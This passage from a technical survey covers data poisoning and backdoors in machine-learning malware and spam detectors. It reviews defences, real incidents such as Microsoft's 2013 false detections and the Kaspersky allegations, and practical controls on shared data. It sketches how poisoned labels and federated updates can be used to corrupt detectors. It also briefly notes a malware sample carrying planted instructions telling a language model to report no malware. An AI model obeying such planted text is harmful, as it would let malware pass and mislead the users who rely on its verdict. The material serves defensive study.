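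Sink may be expected to work better against a large cluster if each model follows the majority label among nearby training files. Suppose 60 clean files and 90 poisoned ones that lie close together are divided among five models. If both kinds are spread evenly, each model gets 12 clean files and 18 poisoned ones, and all five are wrong. If one model gets all the poisoned files, the other four are right and win the vote. With only 30 poisoned files, spreading them evenly gives the right verdict, but so would a single model trained on everything. Spreading poison perfectly evenly therefore adds no protection for a purely local classifier.

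Bena and colleagues used two datasets: Spambase, which contains email features, and Musk2, which describes molecules. After they balanced the classes, Spambase had 2,719 training emails. Their attacker relabelled 2% to 11% of the training points, choosing those nearest the decision boundary or nearest the opposite class. To measure the best that routing could achieve, they first told the defender exactly which points were poisoned. The table gives the average share of the attacked class that each model still classified correctly.

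| Model | Spambase | Musk2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, no defence | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| Single model, poison removed | 87.4% | 84.1% |
| Vote, poison spread evenly | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| Vote, poison sent to one model | 84.5% | 72.2% |

On Spambase, confining the poison recovered more than half of what removing it would have recovered. On Musk2, both voting methods did worse than no defence. Bena and colleagues explain that Musk2 falls into about three clusters and that the attacks concentrated on one or two of them, so routing the poisoned points left some models with few examples from a whole region. Musk2 also had only 1,525 training points to divide among the models. Security datasets with large malware families might have the same clustering problem.

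In practice the defender has to guess which points are risky. Bena and colleagues scored each point by its distance from a linear boundary, from its neighbours with each label and from the centres of the two classes. On Spambase, they counted how many of each point's scores looked suspicious and sent the points with the most to one model. This raised detection by 2.0 percentage points over no defence, compared with 1.4 for assigning points by an ordinary hash. Detection fell by almost 47 percentage points when they treated every point with one suspicious score as risky and sent all of those to one model.

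Even the 2.0 points may be optimistic, because Bena and colleagues tuned the thresholds separately for each attack. Their voting groups had 3 to 33 models, which is too few for a useful guarantee. A vote among 33 models can withstand at most 16 changes to the training data, and 2% of the Spambase training set is 54 emails.

### Spreading risky points apart

Mauri and colleagues took the opposite approach and deliberately separated risky points that lie close together. They fit a linear classifier, mark the points that determine its boundary as the riskiest, remove them and repeat, which gives ten levels of risk. They then divide the data so that each part is as varied as possible, using the distance

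$$d_{ij}=\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}{\max(r_i,r_j)}$$

where $r_i$ is the risk of point $i$. Two risky points count as closer than they really are, so the method tries harder to keep them apart. Mauri and colleagues reason that a wrong label near the boundary then misleads one model, while the others learn from correctly labelled points nearby.

The experiment tested the training method on 4,465 recordings of program behaviour, 1,465 of them malicious, converted to small black-and-white images. The attacker relabelled malware as benign, and five neural networks voted on each verdict. The table shows how many test verdicts stayed the same after the attack.

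| Labels flipped, share of training set | Single model | Random split | Risky points spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.1% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 76.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 76.1% | 78.0% | 77.2% |

Spreading the risky points worked better than a random split at poisoning levels up to 20%. Mauri and colleagues call their measure of performance "certified accuracy", but it describes results under one attack and does not guarantee the same results under others. It also counts verdicts that were wrong before poisoning and stayed wrong. Their unpoisoned model was only about 82% accurate, compared with about 95% in earlier work on the same data. The single model also scored better at 10% poisoning than at 5%, which suggests that the results are very noisy.

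The poisoning rates are also very high. Malware makes up a third of the data, so flipping 20% of all labels means mislabelling about 60% of the malware. At more plausible rates, the method can be slightly worse than doing nothing. With 15 models on handwritten 1s and 7s, it scored 98.9% when 2% of labels were flipped, while a single model scored 99.0% and a random split 99.2%. When 15% were flipped, the method scored 99.0%, the single model 96.7% and the random split 96.6%.

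### Nested training

Nested training also uses a group of models, but only to clean the data for a final model. Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues (2021) described the first version in *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on different subsets of network-traffic data and removed samples on which the classifiers disagreed. The attack put mislabelled samples close to chosen training points and cut accuracy from 95% to below 50%. Venkatesan and colleagues report that ten support vector machines withstood poison making up as much as 30% of the training data.

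*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, explains that the method relies on the models disagreeing more about poisoned samples than about legitimate ones. A large cluster can undermine that. If 6,000 files share a trigger and each model trains on a random half of the data, each model gets about 3,000 of them, so all the models may learn the trigger and agree.

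The malware version adds noise to prevent this. Chadha, in *Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*, lists the steps:

1. Rank the features by importance and add noise to each in proportion to its rank.
2. Rank the samples by how much the models disagree about them.
3. Add the samples to a new training set in that order, retraining and checking performance along the way.

The clean-label attack depends on a few important features, so noise in those features should disturb the poisoned files most.

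Ho and colleagues tested this version on two detectors trained on EMBER. It raised the detection of malware carrying the trigger from 3.42% to 93.2%. Removing poison can't fully explain this gain, because an unpoisoned model caught only 3.57% of the same malware, and nested training raised that figure to 93.2% as well. The trigger alone seems to have caused most of the evasion in this test. The noise, or something else in the retraining, may have made the final model less dependent on the trigger's features.

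*Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2022) reports a "very limited performance penalty" from nested training. Two years later, Severi and colleagues wrote that it takes a lot of computation and degrades the model. Izmailov, De Lucia and Oprea co-wrote both papers, so the later criticism comes partly from the same researchers. Yudin and colleagues expect noise to change a model's output more for unfamiliar samples than for familiar ones, and most for poisoned ones. A strict cut-off could therefore remove new kinds of legitimate software along with the poison.

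### Repairing a trained network

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor after training. In *PBP*, Nguyen and Tran (2024) present a way to do this for neural networks, based on how a backdoor changes the distribution of activations. They report that it needs only 1% of the training data and cuts attack success from 100% to almost zero, including for the backdoor in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, which activation clustering had missed.

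Severi and colleagues had less success with an earlier method, Selective Amnesia, which trains a network on wrong labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on clean data. On a botnet detector, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. A 5% set lowered attack success from about 65% to 30%, and even a 10% set did not eliminate it. Checking that much security data by hand takes experts a long time. Neither repair method suits boosted trees, because they have no activations and a defender can't easily retrain them in small steps.

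### When organisations share model updates

In federated learning, organisations train a common model without sharing their files and traffic logs. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which combines them and returns the result. The server never receives the training samples, so it can't search them for clusters and can only compare the weights.

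All the poison from one organisation arrives in one update, much as splitting by contributor would confine it to one vote. But updates are usually averaged, and averaging doesn't limit how far one participant can shift the result. If nine participants send 0.2 for some weight and an attacker sends 2.2, the average is 0.4, twice the value the other nine sent.

In *FLAegis*, Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) try to exclude the attackers before combining the participants' weights. They treat each participant's weights as one long sequence and replace each number with a letter for the range it falls in, which hides small differences and emphasises large ones. They measure how similar each pair of sequences is and group the participants with spectral clustering, which can determine the number of groups from the data. If there is more than one group, the server divides the participants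 into two groups and excludes the smaller one.

A second step limits the harm from attackers who remain. For each weight, the server estimates where the participants' values are most concentrated and uses that value instead of the average, which in the example would be close to 0.2. Mármol Campos and colleagues report that the combination beat earlier defences against five kinds of attack, from simple label flipping to attacks that adapt to the defence. Their experiments also gave participants different mixes of data.

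The exclusion rule still depends on honest participants resembling one another more than they resemble attackers. Suppose seven banks and three power companies train a shared intrusion detector. The banks mostly face phishing, and the power companies face attacks on industrial equipment. In a model with one weight for each threat, a typical bank might send the update $(1,\,0.2)$ and a power company $(0.2,\,1)$. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates and equals 1 when the directions match, is 0.38 for this pair.

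An attacker who wants the detector to miss industrial attacks could send $(1,\,-0.1)$. This update's similarity to the banks' update is 0.96, so it would join the larger group. The server would exclude the three power companies, and the shared model would lose most of what it had learned about industrial attacks. Replacing the numbers with letters might separate the attacker from the banks, but not if −0.1 and 0.2 fall in the same range.

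The server could compare power companies only with other power companies. That would protect their unusual updates, but it would also make each group easier to take over. If a group had three honest members, an attacker could enroll four fake ones to form a majority, and the server would exclude the honest companies.

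## Reports from deployed systems and threat-sharing practice

In March 2013, poisoned submissions changed the verdicts of a deployed malware detector at Microsoft. The detector used signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware, and Microsoft generated some of them automatically from incoming files. Public evidence of poisoning is weaker for trained classifiers. Google and McAfee have reported suspicious data arriving in bulk, but neither account includes a before-and-after test of a model.

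### False detections at Microsoft

On 6 March 2013, someone sent Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files altered to look like known malware. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

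The systems mistook an altered file for malware and built a signature from code it shared with the clean original, so the signature also matched the original. AndroVenom and the defamation version of Bi-Iocane attack trained detectors in much the same way. A detector trained on a falsely labeled near-copy applies the same label to the genuine program.

In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) count further files, about 300 altered clean files between 6 March and 12 April and about 2,000 junk files from 29 April onwards. Although nobody had seen any of them in normal use, many antivirus companies shared them with one another and added detections for them. One of Microsoft's partners copied a faulty signature and made the same mistake.

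Microsoft's account is good evidence that outsiders can corrupt a detector through its ordinary supply of files. It comes from the company's own investigation, but it identifies the files, the errors and the mechanism that connects them. It is weaker evidence about clustered poisoning. Poisoning a trained classifier often takes many files, but one altered file can be enough to produce a bad signature, so the use of 300 files doesn't show that this attack needed many.

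The sender's purpose is unconfirmed, but Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was looking for weaknesses, first in Microsoft's automation and then in its signatures. They searched three months of records for signs that someone had exploited a signature weakness and found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive.

### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of tricking rivals into flagging clean files. They said it had done this for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013, partly to punish companies that copied its detections. Both spoke anonymously and declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

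Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim itself. It told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had caused it to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Two weeks after the first article, Reuters asked about emails it had obtained, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that they might not be genuine.

Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit, and an executive at the antivirus company Avast suspected that malware writers were tricking the industry for fun. The attacks are much better established than the attacker's identity, since Microsoft, Avast, AVG and Kaspersky all described receiving doctored files.

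AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that such files had arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years. He said the waves stopped after AVG set up special filters and improved its detection engine. This is only weak evidence that the filters worked, since the sender may have had other reasons to stop.

### Labels that spread between vendors

A 2010 experiment by Kaspersky showed how other companies can repeat one company's false label. Kaspersky created harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. According to Reuters, there were ten files, and as many as 14 other companies flagged all of them within a week and a half. Kaspersky says it uploaded 20 files, which would be consistent with Reuters' count if it had falsely flagged only half of them.

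Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them immediately. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never done so itself. The first seven detections may have been independent mistakes, but the later increase looks more like copying.

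Both accounts come from companies that wanted to expose their competitors, and Dr.Web's test apparently involved only two files. They still cast doubt on the assumption, common in clean-label research, that a file's label is safe because several independent engines determine it. Fourteen detections that all originate with one company amount to one opinion, but they would still get a file labeled malicious under *MH-1M*'s threshold of four. EMBER2024's rule handles this better because it counts only products with no known ties to one another, though it can't account for undisclosed ties.

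According to Reuters, antivirus companies had become less willing by 2015 to accept one another's verdicts. But the problem persists, as altered benign files drew an average of 26 detections when Yang and colleagues uploaded them to VirusTotal for their 2026 study.

False labels can also get into the tests that companies use to judge detectors. Batchelder and Jia report that two of the crafted files were in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. The laboratory screened its samples but ultimately trusted the vendors that supplied them. A product that correctly let those two files through could have lost points, which would encourage vendors to copy the false detections.

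### A burst of ransomware variants

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the public case that most resembles a poisoned cluster. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings and identical compile times, and they shared 74% to 98% of their code. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one original file into many variants.

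Some of the variants did not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family. The entry is titled "VirusTotal Poisoning", and its original version listed poisoning machine-learning models as one of the attacker's steps. However, the entry cites no source, names no affected model, and gives no measurements of any detector's behavior before or after. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, places the case at the data-preparation stage, which fits the evidence better.

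The intent is also unclear. Someone who wanted to damage a detector might flood it with broken files labelled as ransomware. A malware author might upload variants to find out which products still recognised them, and a researcher might upload them to test the rewriting program. MITRE lists the actor as unknown.

The harm the burst would do is also unclear. The variants carried the same malicious label as the original, so a detector trained on them would probably become more sensitive to that family. It could start to flag harmless programs that shared code with the broken variants, or give other families too little weight, but neither effect would obviously help a ransomware gang.

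### False spam reports at Gmail

The purpose is easier to infer at Gmail. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported spam as "not spam" in bulk. Spammers benefit directly if a filter learns to accept spam, and there is no obvious innocent reason to mislabel so much of it.

Bursztein describes these campaigns as attempts and does not report that they changed the filter. Users might have noticed little even if one part of the filter had changed, because Gmail combined a large linear classifier, a neural network and a reputation system with other methods. He also doesn't publish the number of reports or their share of the training data, so nobody outside Google can compare the campaigns with laboratory poisoning rates.

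According to MITRE, Check Point Research found a malware prototype, uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025, that contained written instructions for a language model to report no malware. The instructions did not work on the models Check Point tried. This was an attack on finished models, not their training data, and is much easier to observe than poisoning because the evidence is in the file itself. Other recent entries in MITRE's catalogue use "poisoned" for tampered add-ons to AI assistants, which don't involve training a classifier.

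### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal incidents that companies don't publish. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that poisoning was the largest concern among the 28 organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed for a 2020 study. But organisations can worry about attacks they have never experienced, so this finding doesn't show that any of them had been poisoned.

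Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their concerns and experience. They found that poisoning and evasion occur in practice, but that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. Participants worried more about familiar problems such as access control and botnets.

The sample provides little evidence about security classifiers, since only 15 participants (10.8%) worked for IT security organisations. Fewer than a third of all participants said they knew anything about attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, and some declined because they felt they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant. The respondents may therefore take these attacks more seriously than most practitioners do.

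More participants wrote comments about poisoning than about evasion or model theft. That may reflect greater concern, but the poisoning question also came before the other two in the 32-question survey, when participants were probably less tired of writing. Participants who knew more about attacks on machine learning also rated them as more worrying, so surveys of concern partly measure familiarity with the attacks.

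Self-reports can overcount or undercount attacks. Grosse and colleagues found that participants confused deliberate attacks with ordinary failures, so some reported incidents may have been accidents. A successful backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so its victims would have nothing to report. Grosse and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey of 83 practitioners, in which Boenisch and colleagues found low security awareness. Low awareness makes missed attacks more likely.

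Newer work has not settled the question. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that its industry sample was too small to generalise from. A larger survey would still mostly collect respondents' impressions without records that connect training data to changes in a model.

### Controls on shared data

Companies must decide how to handle shared data without waiting for better incident statistics. Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (2026), by the leader of GitHub's Dependabot team, describes how one large consumer of such data does it. Dependabot warns developers when their projects depend on vulnerable or malicious packages, and it monitors more than 30 million code repositories. In 2026 the team expanded its malware warnings from one package ecosystem to eight by importing reports from a community database.

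GitHub sends out Dependabot warnings without having a person read each one first. The Dependabot lead argues that reviewing every record would only create a growing backlog and tire the reviewers. The team instead limits how many warnings one import can create, watches for unusual volumes and makes sure it can reverse a whole import at once. Each record must also be traceable to the exact change in the outside database that introduced it.

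These measures are mainly meant to contain honest mistakes, such as a report filed under the wrong package name. The article gives no figures on how well they work. Dependabot generates its warnings directly from the imported records, without a classifier that learns from them. Applying the same measures to training data is a reasonable but untested extension.

MITRE's recommendations against poisoned training data, as PromptRiskDB reproduces them, include recording where a dataset came from, checking for altered data and labels, and evaluating the trained model. These recommendations are general and come without measured effects.

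A worked example shows where each control could help. Suppose a company trains a malware detector on shared files. One afternoon the company receives 400 near-copies of a little-known printer driver, and 12 antivirus products flag them as malicious. It has never before received more than 20 near-copies of one program in a day.

#### Holding the files

An import limit stops the 400 files from entering the training set automatically. A real malware outbreak can also produce hundreds of near-identical files in an afternoon, so the limit may hold back real malware too. The company can still use its other defences to stop the files from running while they are kept out of training.

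Measurements support waiting as a way to catch malware that products miss at first, but false detections don't necessarily fade with time. When Joyce and colleagues rescanned files for EMBER2024, they found thousands of malicious ones that every product had initially missed. Microsoft corrected its three mistakes within hours, but the false labels in the Kaspersky and Dr.Web experiments spread over the following days. A company that only waits a week might see the driver's 12 detections rise to 20.

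#### Grouping near-copies

The company then groups the files to judge them together. In the ransomware case, the identical compile times would have been enough to connect the samples. Code similarity alone would have been less reliable. It was as low as 74% between samples, so a rule that required 80% would have missed some pairs.

The experiments with density-based clustering give this step limited support. In the tests by Utomo and colleagues, HDBSCAN found some of the poisoned files, but fewer when the trigger values were ordinary. Those files shared only a trigger, which makes them harder to group than near-copies of one driver. Versions of the genuine driver would also form a dense group, so finding a dense group only justifies a closer look.

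#### Checking who really supplied the label

Suppose one antivirus vendor flagged the driver first, and nine others that receive its data followed over the next two days. Those ten detections should count as one. Adding the detections from the other two products gives the driver three independent detections instead of 12. Under EMBER2024's rule, three is too few to label the file malicious and too many to label it benign, so the company would leave it out of its training data.

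The company also has to check whether it was the original source of a report it receives. The Dependabot lead warns that an organisation's own reports can return through a community database under someone else's name and look like confirmation. To prevent this, his team keeps a fingerprint of everything it contributes and discards incoming records that match.

After the March 2013 attack, Microsoft required companies that shared samples to attest where the samples came from. It also stopped its automated rules from giving "credit" for detections, which presumably reduced the influence of other vendors' verdicts. Batchelder and Jia do not say how many false detections these changes prevented. The case for independent labels is still fairly strong because the vendor experiments measured the problem these labels address, although nobody has measured how much they help a trained classifier.

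Sharov advised each company to analyse every file itself. That is impractical for millions of files, but a company could analyse a few representative files from one suspicious group. An analyst who ran the altered driver and compared it with the manufacturer's version would probably discover that the label was false.

#### Limiting the group's weight

If the analyst can't decide, the company can add the group to the training set but cap its total weight. Suppose the detector follows the local majority and already has ten clean copies of the driver labelled benign. At full weight, the 400 new files would outweigh them. If the whole group counts as only five files, each has a weight of 0.0125 and the benign label wins ten to five. With only three clean copies, the benign label would still lose, five to three.

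Yang and colleagues recommend such limits on similar files but did not test them. The same rule would also reduce a genuine malware family with 400 variants to the weight of five files, so the detector might learn to recognise that family less well.

Bursztein recommends limiting contributors instead, either by capping the number of examples per user or by giving a user's examples less weight as they submit more. The reasoning is the same as for splitting training data by contributor. If each account can supply ten files, an attacker needs 40 accounts to submit all 400. Bursztein notes that account limits elsewhere have created a busy black market in accounts, so this control makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The added expense depends on the price of an account that the company would trust, which his article does not estimate.

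#### Retraining and comparing

The company now trains a new model that includes the group. Bursztein suggests two checks before release. The first is to test the model on a "golden" dataset of carefully chosen attacks and normal content, which every new model must classify correctly. The second is to run the old and new models on the same live traffic and examine the differences, while only the old model's verdicts take effect.

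The second check is more likely to catch a targeted attack. Suppose the genuine driver accounts for one in 100,000 files that customers open. A golden dataset of 5,000 randomly chosen files has about a 95% chance of not containing it, while ten million files of live traffic would contain about 100 copies. If the old model accepts those copies and the new one blocks them, the company finds the damage before any customer does.

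Looking only at overall accuracy would be much less useful, as the Bi-Iocane experiments showed. But no similar experiment has measured how often comparing models on live traffic catches poison. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger hasn't yet appeared in the traffic. If the company uses a golden dataset, it has to get the files from a safer source than the shared feed, given what happened to AV-Test.

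#### Rolling back

GitHub can withdraw a batch of bad warnings in minutes by deleting the records, but deleting poisoned training files does not change a model that has already learned from them. A company whose model has been poisoned must restore an earlier version and retrain without the poisoned group, so it needs a record of which imports went into each version. Until retraining finishes, the earlier model won't recognise malware that the company has learned about since.

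Microsoft's eight-hour correction shows that a company can reverse faulty signatures quickly, but it doesn't show how long retraining a large classifier would take. Reversing one import also works only if all the poisoned files arrived in it. If the attacker had sent two copies of the driver a day for 200 days, the import limit would never have taken effect and the files would be spread over 200 batches. The company would have to find them by contributor or by similarity, and many of its earlier models would already have been trained on some of them.
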